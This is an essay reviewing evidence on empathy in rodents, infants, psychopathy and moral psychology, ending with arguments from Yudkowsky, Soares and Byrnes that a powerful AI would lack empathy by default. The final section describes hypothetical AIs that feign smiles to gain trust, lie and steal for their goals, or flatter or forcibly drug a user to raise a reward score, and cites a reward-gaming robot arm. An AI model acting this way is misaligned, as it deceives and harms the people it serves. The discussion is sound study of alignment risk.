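Prairie voles are North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) separated pairs of voles and gave one of each pair five mild shocks out of the other's sight. When the two met again, the unshocked vole usually began licking and grooming its companion within a minute, and did so for longer than after a separation without shocks. Shocked voles that rested alone were still anxious on a later test, but those that spent the same time with a companion had recovered.

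The vole that had not been shocked seemed to become stressed too. When a clear barrier with holes separated it from its shocked companion, levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rose together in the two animals, and one animal's level accounted for 82% of the variation in the other's. After a separation without shocks, the figure was below 1%. Both animals showed signs of stress, but only the unshocked vole groomed more. Burkett and colleagues take this as evidence that voles distinguish their own distress from another's.

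The voles comforted mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates, but not strangers. They stopped comforting anyone when the researchers blocked the hormone oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex, but blocking it in a neighbouring region made no difference. Meadow voles, a closely related species in which the mother raises the young alone and for less time, didn't comfort their companions.

This comparison fits Hrdy's account well, but the two species also differ in whether they form pairs, so it can't show that shared child-rearing was the cause. The voles' motives are also uncertain. Voles that could touch their stressed companions showed no rise in corticosterone, so giving comfort may have calmed them too.

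*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah et al., 2020) tested whether rats would avoid hurting another rat. The researchers let 24 rats press either of two levers for a sugar pellet and noted which lever each rat preferred. For the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave a neighboring rat a one-second shock. Nine rats clearly shifted to the other lever, pressing the harmful one 25% to 80% less. The rest showed no clear change.

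In one control group, no rat got a shock, and one of the 14 rats switched levers. In another, the neighbour got shocks whichever lever the rat pressed, and none of the eight rats switched. The neighbour's distress therefore wasn't enough to make rats give up their favourite lever, and they switched only when that lever caused it.

When the lever that shocked a neighbour gave two pellets and the harmless lever gave one, the rats as a group moved away from the harmful lever. They did not do so when the harmful lever gave three. They therefore seem to have been willing to give up one pellet, but not two, to spare a neighbour a shock.

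None of this shows that the rats cared about their neighbours. A rat might avoid the lever because it dislikes hearing squeals, just as it would avoid a lever that set off a loud buzzer. Rats that had felt shocks avoided the lever more, which fits the perception-action model, but they may simply have learned that squeals go with pain. In rats, sharing another's pain may be little different from disliking the signs of it.

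### Mice and unconscious companions

Early in 2025, three research groups reported that mice care for unconscious companions. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mice that met an anaesthetized companion licked it, bit at its mouth and pulled its tongue. Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* reports that they pulled the tongue more than half the time. When the researchers put a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the tongue-pulling removed it 80% of the time.

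Grooming around the face and mouth seems to help unresponsive mice recover sooner, according to *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong). *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a connection between the tongue and the brain. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) found that mice were distressed when they met an anaesthetized companion, and that this distress prompted them to act.

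Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, doubts that the mice in the first of these studies were trying to revive other mice. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the sleeping mice used for comparison lay on their bellies. An upturned face with an open mouth may simply trigger grooming, and a grooming mouse will pull at whatever it finds there. Arakawa adds that mice also eat their young under some conditions, so inferring a wish to rescue from their behavior raises the question of whether they also have a wish to murder.

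The behaviour could still have evolved because it saves lives, even if no mouse knows that pulling a tongue clears an airway. Whit Tao, one of the researchers, argues in OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025) that the behaviour must be instinctive, because these mice had never met an unconscious mouse. That is good evidence that they hadn't learned this particular response, but they may have learned parts of it from a lifetime of grooming other mice. They were also much more likely to help a familiar mouse than a stranger.

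### What "innate" means

People call a trait innate for several different reasons:

- It is present at birth.
- Nearly every member of the species has it.
- Differences between individuals come partly from their genes.
- Natural selection favoured it.
- It develops without anyone having to learn it.

A trait can meet some of these conditions and not others. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, but they learned this preference in the womb. Adult teeth appear years after birth, but growing them requires no learning. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so selection can't have produced a special ability to read, but genes account for much of the difference between good and poor readers.

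The last condition matters most for AI, because a machine might learn from similar experience whatever part of empathy people learn.

### What twins can and cannot show

Twin studies concern the third condition on the list. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in empathy, and nothing else explains it, genes are probably responsible. A simple formula estimates heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences:

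*h*² = 2 × (*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal))

Each *r* is the correlation between twins. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* found that parents' reports of empathy correlated at 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. The formula gives 2 × (0.75 − 0.42) = 0.66. A more careful model attributed 59% to genes and 15% to the environment that twins share, such as their home. But parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, which would inflate the estimate of the genetic share.

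In 2020, Lior Abramson and colleagues combined the results of twin studies and found that genes accounted for about 48% of the differences in affective empathy and about 27% in cognitive empathy. The shared environment accounted for about 12% of the differences in cognitive empathy and had no clear effect on affective empathy. *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition* (Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of a genetic effect on recognizing emotions in faces and voices, which is part of cognitive empathy. Among the 344 seven-year-old twins tested, identical twins were no more alike at this than fraternal twins.

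These figures depend on how researchers measure empathy. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* examined the DNA of 46,861 people who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants accounted for only 11% of the differences in their scores, and the researchers could not confirm an effect for any single variant. Such studies miss rare variants, so they usually give lower figures than twin studies.

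Even an exact figure for heritability would not show how much of empathy is inborn, because heritability describes differences between people and leaves out what they have in common. Having two legs is inborn, but its heritability is very low because most people with fewer lost one to an accident or disease. Conversely, reading ability is highly heritable even though people have to learn to read. The twin studies show that genes help explain why some people are more empathic than others, and they suggest that upbringing matters more for understanding feelings than for sharing them. They can't show whether a child could develop empathy without learning it.

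### Babies who may or may not prefer helpers

The earlier empathy appears, the less time there has been to learn it. Newborns cry when others cry, and a famous experiment seemed to show that babies also care how others treat each other. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered the two characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

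Other laboratories had trouble repeating these findings. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* describes two attempts to repeat a related puppet experiment in which 75% of babies had preferred the helper. In the new attempts, 62.5% and 50% did, and neither result was clearly different from chance. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

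The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Its fourth project, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2025, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories and could use the results of 567. In the hill experiment, 49.3% of the babies chose the helper. A result so close to half, from so many babies, is strong evidence that this experiment doesn't reliably produce a preference for helpers at that age.

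The result is weaker evidence about what babies are like. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, write in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that they can't tell whether it reflects the babies, the method or the COVID-19 pandemic, when some of the testing took place. Even a clear preference for helpers would not have shown empathy, because a baby might want a helpful character nearby without caring about the climber.

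Evidence from slightly older children is also mixed. According to Burkett and colleagues, children begin to comfort others in their second year. But *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that toddlers under three, observed in their usual surroundings, mostly ignored a crying classmate, though a few seemed to become distressed themselves. Some toddlers who comfort their mother when she pretends to have hurt her finger may therefore do nothing for another child. Children also have a lot of time to learn before they reliably comfort others.

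### The case that empathy is learned

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018) that even emotional contagion is largely learned. A child can catch a feeling from a face only if the child's brain connects the sight of that expression with the feeling. Heyes thinks ordinary associative learning creates this connection, just as a dog learns to connect the sound of a tin opener with food.

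Children have many chances to learn such connections. A baby hears its own cries when it is distressed, so it links the sound of crying with distress, and another baby's cries can then distress it too. Parents often imitate their babies' expressions, so a baby who feels happy sees a happy face. A loud bang may frighten a mother and child together, so the child sees her fear while feeling afraid. Later, words for feelings create more links.

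Heyes's account explains some of the animal findings as easily as the perception-action model does. Rats that have felt shocks are more reluctant to shock a neighbour, which Heyes would expect because they have had the chance to link squeals with their own pain. Preston and de Waal could accept much of this, since in their model people also draw on their own experience. They and Heyes disagree mainly over whether natural selection produced a special mechanism for matching one's feelings to another's, or only a general ability to learn, which does the matching when parents and surroundings provide the right experience.

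The best evidence that empathy isn't purely learned comes from animals with little relevant experience, such as the mice that had never met an unconscious companion. The difference between the two kinds of vole also seems to suggest something inborn, though upbringing might explain some of it, because prairie voles grow up with two attentive parents and meadow voles with one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to raise each species with foster parents of the other and then test whether the fostered voles comforted others as adults.

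Some parts of the process must be inborn. A baby doesn't learn to find pain unpleasant or contact comforting, and Heyes's account needs such feelings to exist before anything can be linked with them. The evidence from parenting circuits and oxytocin also suggests that mammals inherit some motive to care for those close to them. It seems likely that genes supply the basic feelings and at least part of the motive to care, and that experience largely determines how well people understand others' feelings, which feelings they share and whom they care about.

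If that is right, the premise that empathy is an evolved trait is only partly true, which weakens the argument that an AI would have no empathy by default. A machine that learns from people could acquire some of what children learn from them, most likely cognitive empathy, because it depends most on information. The rest would be harder to acquire, because a child links the sound of crying to distress that the child already feels, and a machine may have no distress to link it to. Heyes's account also doesn't explain concern for others. It explains how a child comes to feel bad when a brother cries, but the child could stop feeling bad either by comforting him or by shutting the door to block out the sound.

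## Whether human moral behaviour depends on empathy

A child who shuts the door on a crying brother may still know that he should have comforted him, and a child who does comfort his brother may do it only because their mother is watching. People who say that morality depends on empathy may therefore mean any of three things:

- Children need empathy to develop a moral sense.
- Adults need empathy to judge that something is right or wrong.
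- People need empathy to act well.

The first claim could be true even if the others are false, because people might need empathy only while they are learning morality.

### Feeling and reason

Sentimentalists hold that morality rests on feeling, and rationalists hold that it rests on reason. *Reid's Ethics* (Cuneo, 2026) lists Samuel Clarke and Richard Price among the early rationalists. Their best-known opponents were Hume and Smith.

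Hume thought that when people hear a cry of pain, they infer the feeling behind it, and their idea of that feeling becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. In his view, they disapprove of a cruel act because they share the distress it causes, which displeases them. But he noticed that people sympathize more with their neighbours than with foreigners, yet approve equally of the same good qualities "in China as in England". He explained this by saying that they correct for their own position by taking a "general point of view". Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, calls this bad psychology because people rarely take such a view. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defends an explanation close to Hume's, arguing that empathy deserves a larger role in moral judgement when people regulate it.

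For Smith, sympathy means imagining oneself in another's situation. To sympathize with a man whose only son has died is to imagine what one would suffer as that man, with his character as well as his loss. But Smith doubted that such feelings do much to restrain people. He described a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributed this horror to reason, principle and conscience, because he thought benevolence was far too weak to explain it.

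Immanuel Kant went further, holding that an action has true moral worth only if the person acts "not from inclination but from duty". His example was a man so weighed down by his own sorrows that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who helps them anyway because he ought to. Kant still saw a use for sympathy. He later urged people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful feelings these places stir up can lead people to act when the thought of duty alone might not.

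No experiment can settle what gives an action moral worth. But experiments can test whether feeling for others changes what people do.

### Taking someone else's shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson has studied that question for decades. He uses "empathy" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which are closer to concern than to shared feeling, and he contrasts them with personal distress. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that these feelings make another person's welfare a terminal goal.

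In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) use a story about two colleagues to explain how to test whether people help for selfish reasons. Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, who can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets, she walks past Frank to invite John, which suggests she wanted the concert. Batson's experiments similarly let people get whatever a selfish helper would want without having to help.

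The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched what seemed to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student to consider taking her place. Some students had to watch eight more rounds if they refused, while others could leave. To vary how much the students felt for Elaine, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire that made her values seem either very similar to their own or very different.

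| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% took her place | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Someone who only wants to stop feeling distressed will leave when leaving is easy, however strong the distress is. Most students who thought Elaine was different from them left, while most who thought she was similar stayed to help, as they would if they wanted her shocks to stop. Each group had only 11 students, but later experiments with other kinds of need produced the same pattern.

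Batson and his colleagues also tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had a chance to befriend her. Some believed nobody would know if they refused. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when their decision was secret.

Someone might also help Elaine for a selfish reason, because they expect the memory of her to trouble them if they leave. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues led some people to expect that the memory wouldn't trouble them, and those who felt empathy still helped. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people help when they feel at one with the other person, so that they are in a sense helping themselves. They measured this feeling partly by asking people to choose from pairs of circles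 that overlapped to different degrees. But someone who chooses heavily overlapping circles to describe a friendship doesn't believe that he and his friend are the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who believed he existed in two bodies would be delusional.

Some selfish explanations of helping remain. Prinz points out that Batson tested guilt and the pleasure of helping separately, but did not rule out that the two together explain the results. Nor has anyone tested whether people help because they think God is watching. Sealed envelopes would not rule this out, since people who believe it would think God could still see what they did. A 2018 study of 680 people confirmed that empathy is associated with helping, but did not show why.

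Empathy also had less effect when helping was more painful. When the researchers told students that Elaine's shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a lot of empathy became less willing to help if they could leave. In the formula for *U*, their *a* was probably above zero but too small to outweigh the pain.

The experiments are good evidence that concern can lead people to make some sacrifice to help others. They are weaker evidence about affective empathy, because a student could care about Elaine without feeling anything like her pain. Prinz makes this point in a companion paper, *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality* (2011), and leaves open that concern might be necessary for morality even if empathy is not. Batson (2009) does not claim that empathy is the only source of altruism.

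### Moving one child up the list

Batson also found that concern can make people act unfairly. In an experiment in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), people listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. They could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. Nearly three quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those who had tried to listen objectively.

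In a related experiment, people who favoured someone they felt for often agreed that this was less fair than treating everyone alike. They had acted against their own judgement of what was fair, which their concern had not changed.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that such results are typical. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it directs attention to one person and away from everyone else. He also argues that it is insensitive to numbers, since a thousand deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than one. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave about twice as much as people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Prinz adds that empathy is stronger toward people like oneself. He cites brain scans in which white and Chinese participants each responded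 more to pain in members of their own group.

Bloom and Prinz both prefer concern, which Bloom calls compassion, to shared feeling. Prinz gives the example of a drug addict enjoying another dose. Someone who shared her feelings would be happy, but someone concerned for her would be worried. Prinz also thinks concern doesn't depend on how close or similar the other person is, but Batson's experiment suggests that it often does. Besides sharing Sheri's feelings, the listeners wanted her to get help, and so other children had to wait longer. Concern for one person can be as partial as shared feeling, so people who want to be fair seem to need a principle as well.

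Defenders of empathy can accept all this and reply that a principled person still has to notice that someone is suffering. Prinz agrees that empathy sometimes helps people notice, as when a speaker sees from a friend's face that a remark has hurt him. But he thinks empathy is an unreliable guide to which harms matter most.

### Judging without sharing the victim's feelings

Prinz, a sentimentalist, thinks moral judgements consist of emotions, but not of emotions shared with the person affected. An onlooker who sees a pickpocket at work feels angry, while the victim, who hasn't noticed, feels nothing. When someone gives money to a beggar, the beggar feels grateful and the onlooker feels admiration. People also condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts.

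These examples are a strong objection to the claim that every moral judgement requires empathy. They are weaker evidence that judgements consist of anger and admiration, since those feelings might instead follow from the judgement. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, reviewed the experimental evidence and found no compelling case that emotion of any kind is necessary or sufficient for moral judgement.

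An adult who condemns theft without thinking of the victim might still have learned to condemn it through empathy, but Prinz thinks punishment could have been enough. Suppose a girl hits another child, and her father shouts at her and sends her to her room. She feels frightened and sad, and she worries about losing his love. Later she copies his outrage when she sees someone else hit a child. In this way she comes to feel bad about hitting, even if she never thinks about the child she hurt.

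However, her father's anger may teach her only that hitting gets her into trouble. Most children seem to learn more than that. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three make this distinction. Teachers punish both offences, so Prinz needs to explain why punishment teaches children to treat the two rules differently. One possible explanation is that hitting makes someone cry.

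### What psychopathy can test

People with psychopathy have weak affective empathy, so they seem to offer a natural test of all three claims. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task about hitting and talking in class to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, but they tended to treat conventions as moral rules, saying that even harmless offences would be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. They also referred to the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when explaining their answers.

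Blair's explanation was that a child normally finds another's distress unpleasant and so comes to see harming people as bad in itself, while a child who doesn't react to distress learns only that adults forbid certain things. But inmates who hoped for release also had a reason to condemn everything.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to design a test that prisoners could not pass by calling every act a moral wrong. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick these out. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some of the individual traits that make up psychopathy predicted performance, as did IQ.

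*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the differences between people (0.14² ≈ 0.02). In unpublished studies the correlation was only 0.03. Many of the studies asked whether it is right to kill one person to save several, and the researchers treated a yes as unusual. A sincere utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good overall, would therefore give answers that the analysis weakly linked to psychopathy.

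Psychopaths may know what is wrong but not care, which Marshall and colleagues consider the simplest interpretation. Or they may know only what other people call wrong, as an atheist may know which foods a religion forbids. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either what they personally found acceptable or what society would accept. The results suggest that people with high psychopathy scores differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

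People with psychopathy may also have a narrower deficit that standard tests miss. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles and reveal little about how people judge causing distress. When the researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's answers.

Psychopaths may not lack affective empathy altogether. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of emotional interactions between two hands, and again while someone touched their own hands in similar ways. When participants simply watched the films, the brain areas that responded to being touched were less active in the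 psychopaths than in the others. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to feel with the people in the films.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cautions that brain activity alone can't show that the psychopaths felt anything. If Meffert and colleagues are right, though, many psychopaths can share other people's feelings but don't do so habitually. That ability doesn't protect a robbery victim if the robber uses it only when a researcher asks him to.

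Psychopathy is a poor test of the developmental claim for another reason. Psychopaths also tend to feel less fear and sadness than other people, and many are impulsive. Prinz argues that a child who doesn't mind being punished will learn little from punishment, so low fear could explain psychopaths' bad behaviour as well as low empathy does. Researchers can't separate the two explanations by studying people who have both deficits.

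Young offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of unusual moral reasoning than adults with those traits, according to SPSP's *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals*. Perhaps they catch up later, which would suggest a slower way to learn morality. Or perhaps they get better at giving the answers people want.

### How well empathy predicts aggression

Less empathic people are only slightly more aggressive than others, which suggests that empathy is not the main thing that stops people from hurting each other. In *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014) combined 106 results from students, prisoners and other adults. They found a correlation of −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in aggression. If both traits are normally distributed, about 54% of the less empathic half of the population would also be in the more aggressive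 half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

| Kind of aggression | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|
| Verbal | −0.20 |
| Physical | −0.12 |
| Sexual | −0.09 |

Most of these studies asked people to rate their own empathy, and callous people may not know or admit how callous they are. Better measures might reveal a stronger link. Empathy can also vary more between situations than between people. In Tania Singer's experiment, men showed much less empathic brain activity when an unfair player was in pain than when a fair one was. Such a man could score high on an empathy questionnaire and still attack someone who had cheated him. Empathy may therefore still restrain people toward those they feel it for, despite the weak correlation.

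Another meta-analysis, *The relation between empathy and offending* (van Langen, Wissink and colleagues), compared offenders with other people in 38 studies. On average, the offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower in cognitive empathy but only 0.19 lower in affective empathy. The larger gap in cognitive empathy is surprising if affective empathy is what keeps people from crime. A possible explanation is that cognitive empathy correlates with intelligence, and offenders who get caught tend to score lower on intelligence tests.

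Empathy is more closely related to helping than to aggression. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying* combined 20 studies and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.33 between empathy and standing up for victims of bullying. Empathy therefore accounts for about 10% of the differences between people in defending victims, compared with 1% of the differences in aggression. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different people and measures, but the difference makes sense. Almost everyone has several reasons not to hit a classmate, including the risk of being punished by a teacher. A child who defends a victim may get hit, and has fewer reasons to do it apart from caring about the victim.

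### Conscience without easy mind-reading

Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that they can still be conscientious moral agents. Some describe reasoning explicitly, often with great effort, about what other people need and what they owe them. They may care intensely about fairness and be upset when others break rules. Psychopaths often read people easily but treat them badly. Kennett concluded that moral agents need a concern to act on good reasons, much as Kant had thought, and that they can have this concern without empathy.

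The main objection is that Kennett's examples mostly involve difficulty with cognitive empathy. An autistic woman may fail to notice that a colleague is upset, but be very distressed and eager to help once someone tells her. She may have learned to care about others through affective empathy or concern, as sentimentalists would expect. Some researchers add that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too.

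The evidence on affective empathy in autism is mixed. Prinz cites a study by Blair in which autistic children responded normally to pictures of people in distress, and another study in which autistic participants scored lower than others on six empathy scales but higher on personal distress. He suggests autistic people may be upset by what they see without attributing suffering to the person in the picture. If he is right, Kennett's argument is stronger than her critics allow, though autistic people vary too much for one explanation to fit them all.

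Together, autism and psychopathy show that cognitive empathy is a poor measure of conscience. They show much less clearly what role affective empathy plays, because many autistic people have it and psychopaths lack other things too.

### What else keeps people decent

The claim about moral judgement is the weakest of the three. People condemn crimes even when they can't picture a victim, and most psychopaths can at least say which acts are wrong. Empathy may still change how bad an act seems, particularly when the harm is fear or humiliation.

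The claim that children need empathy to learn morality remains open. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before 16 months of age. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied and stole without apparent remorse and reasoned about moral problems like young children. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they usually keep their knowledge of right and wrong. This suggests that some kind of emotional response matters more while children are learning morality than afterwards. But the evidence comes from only two people, and both had emotional problems well beyond a lack of empathy.

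The third claim is false if it means that every good act needs empathy. It holds up as the milder claim that concern makes people more willing to help when helping requires sacrifice and nobody would blame them for walking away. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that people refrain from harm mainly because they share their victims' feelings.

Fear of punishment restrains some people. When the Montreal police went on strike for a day in October 1969, robbers raided several banks and crowds looted shops in the city centre. But most people in Montreal stole nothing that day, so something other than the police restrained them. Some may have worried about what their neighbours would think, and others may have feared God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on altruism cite evidence that fear of divine punishment affects behaviour more than hope of divine reward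 does.

Many people also obey rules when they have nothing to fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that humans have an inborn capacity to pick up the norms of their group and then want to follow them as ends in themselves. This would explain why people wait their turn in a queue of strangers they will never see again. Habit could produce the same behaviour without that desire, since people often repeat what others once rewarded. Guilt may also play a part, and Prinz cites many studies that link it to helping.

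Moral principles guide behaviour less reliably than people tend to think. In a 1997 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students had to decide whether they or another student would get the more attractive of two tasks. The researchers gave them a coin they could toss in private to make the choice fairly. Of the ten who tossed it, nine gave themselves the better task, which had about a 1% chance of happening if they had all followed the coin. In a later version, students who sat in front of a mirror did follow it.

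The looters and the students both had a chance to do wrong without being caught. Fear of punishment and concern for reputation depend on other people finding out and being strong enough to respond, so they restrain the powerful less than the weak. Guilt, principle and concern for others can also fail, but they can restrain even someone who has nothing to fear.

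## The argument that an AI would have no empathy by default

A sufficiently powerful AI might have nothing to fear from people. How well it treated them would then depend largely on whether it cared about them. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, written before large language models existed, gives one reason to expect that it would not. He argues that humans share one another's feelings because of the peculiar way they predict one another, and that a machine could predict people differently.

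### Predicting people without feeling for them

Scientists can understand gravity by watching how things move and building a theory. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could understand another person's brain this way in a lifetime, because brains are too complicated for anyone to find the right theory. But everyone has a brain very similar to the other person's. A woman who wonders how her brother will react to losing his job can imagine losing hers and notice what she feels like doing. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy". It is a method of cognitive empathy, and it doesn't require her to care what happens to him.

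Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" for hurting when someone else hurts and smiling when they smile, which is affective empathy. In his account, it grew out of predicting other people by putting oneself in their states. A brain that already did this needed only a small change to feel pleasure or pain at those states. The change spread because it won people friends, since someone who winces when friends wince will avoid angering them in all kinds of situations. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable human is usually the one who can call on the most friends.

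A computer can reassign its memory and processors immediately, whereas a person in a dark room can't temporarily use the visual parts of the brain for hearing. An AI could therefore predict a person by running a separate model, built quite differently from itself, without changing its own motives. Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes."

His example is a paperclip maximizer that still needs people's cooperation. It would learn what makes people trust it, and might display a smile whenever it made paperclips. He compares how it sees people to how a person would see a complicated saw with levers, some of which make it dispense coins and others fire a bullet. Anyone who had to work with such a saw would study it closely but feel nothing for it.

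Even in humans, it is doubtful that predicting a feeling leads to sharing it. One reader of a later essay on empathy described winning a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay and chuckling. The reader had simulated the dismay well enough to enjoy it, so simulation alone doesn't make people share a feeling. This weakens Yudkowsky's account of how human empathy arose but supports his conclusion about machines, because it suggests that any mind can predict a feeling without sharing it.

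His remarks about computers fit the hand-written programs of 2009 better than today's neural networks. A language model uses the same network to continue a widow's diary or a tax lawyer's letter and to write its own replies, rather than loading a separate program for each person it predicts. If reusing one's own machinery to predict others leads to shared feeling, a language model has many opportunities to develop it. But it learns to predict millions of authors before developers train it to speak as anyone in particular, so it may have no feelings of its own to reuse.

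Yudkowsky shows at most that an AI could understand people without affective empathy. Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that an AI probably would lack it, because human empathy seems to depend on quirks of the human mind and a very different mind is unlikely to end up with the same thing. Even an AI with something similar might lose it in unfamiliar ways. People know that power corrupts humans, but they wouldn't know what corrupts an AI or when to watch for it.

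### Two ways to do something difficult

Byrnes gives a more direct argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its aims. Such a system isn't malicious, but it doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He agrees that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, since most things aren't ruthless sociopaths.

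But a clod of earth can't found a company. An AI that chose its actions at random would never do so either, so something must steer it toward the rare sequences of actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two things can do this for a very capable AI:

- **Goal-directed search.** The AI has preferences about the future and looks for actions that will satisfy them. Byrnes calls this consequentialism.
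- **Imitation.** The AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that.

DeepMind's Go programs illustrate the difference. One part of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and by itself it played like a fairly good amateur. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. It played against itself and learned from whatever led to wins. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

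Byrnes holds that search produces ruthless AI unless someone prevents it. Imitation doesn't, because the people it copies mostly aren't ruthless, but he thinks it can't go far beyond what people already know. He sees two possible futures. In the first, which he thinks is more likely, language models continue to rely on imitation and never become superintelligent, and someone eventually builds a superintelligence by another method. In the second, someone finds a way to give language models the full power of search. In both, the superintelligence gets its abilities from search, so it is ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

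### Whether search has to be ruthless

Suppose an AI's score depends on how happy its user seems. Solving the user's problem would score 6, flattery 7 and drugging the user by force 10. A weak system that never thinks of the drug will choose flattery. Improving its search makes the result worse, because a stronger system will think of the drug and choose it if nothing in the score counts against doing so.

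Researchers have seen harmless versions of this. In 2017, DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Byrnes says that people who worked with such systems in the 2010s came to expect this kind of behavior.

One reader objected that a planner searches over its own model of the world rather than the world itself. It gives each imagined outcome a learned value, so it might learn to value keeping promises. The same reader acknowledged that a powerful search could find plans that the AI wrongly scores as promise-keeping, much as the robot arm found a way to raise the bottom of a block. But an AI that exploits errors in its own model will also fail at ordinary tasks. Developers will have to solve that problem to make the AI useful, and the solution might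 protect its better values too.

Humans are an obvious counterexample to the claim that search is ruthless, since they make plans and most of them care about other people. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, especially an inborn reward for other people's approval, which he describes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*. He therefore claims that decency requires a mechanism that nobody yet knows how to build. He thinks a solution probably exists, but says it might require an AI to grow up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

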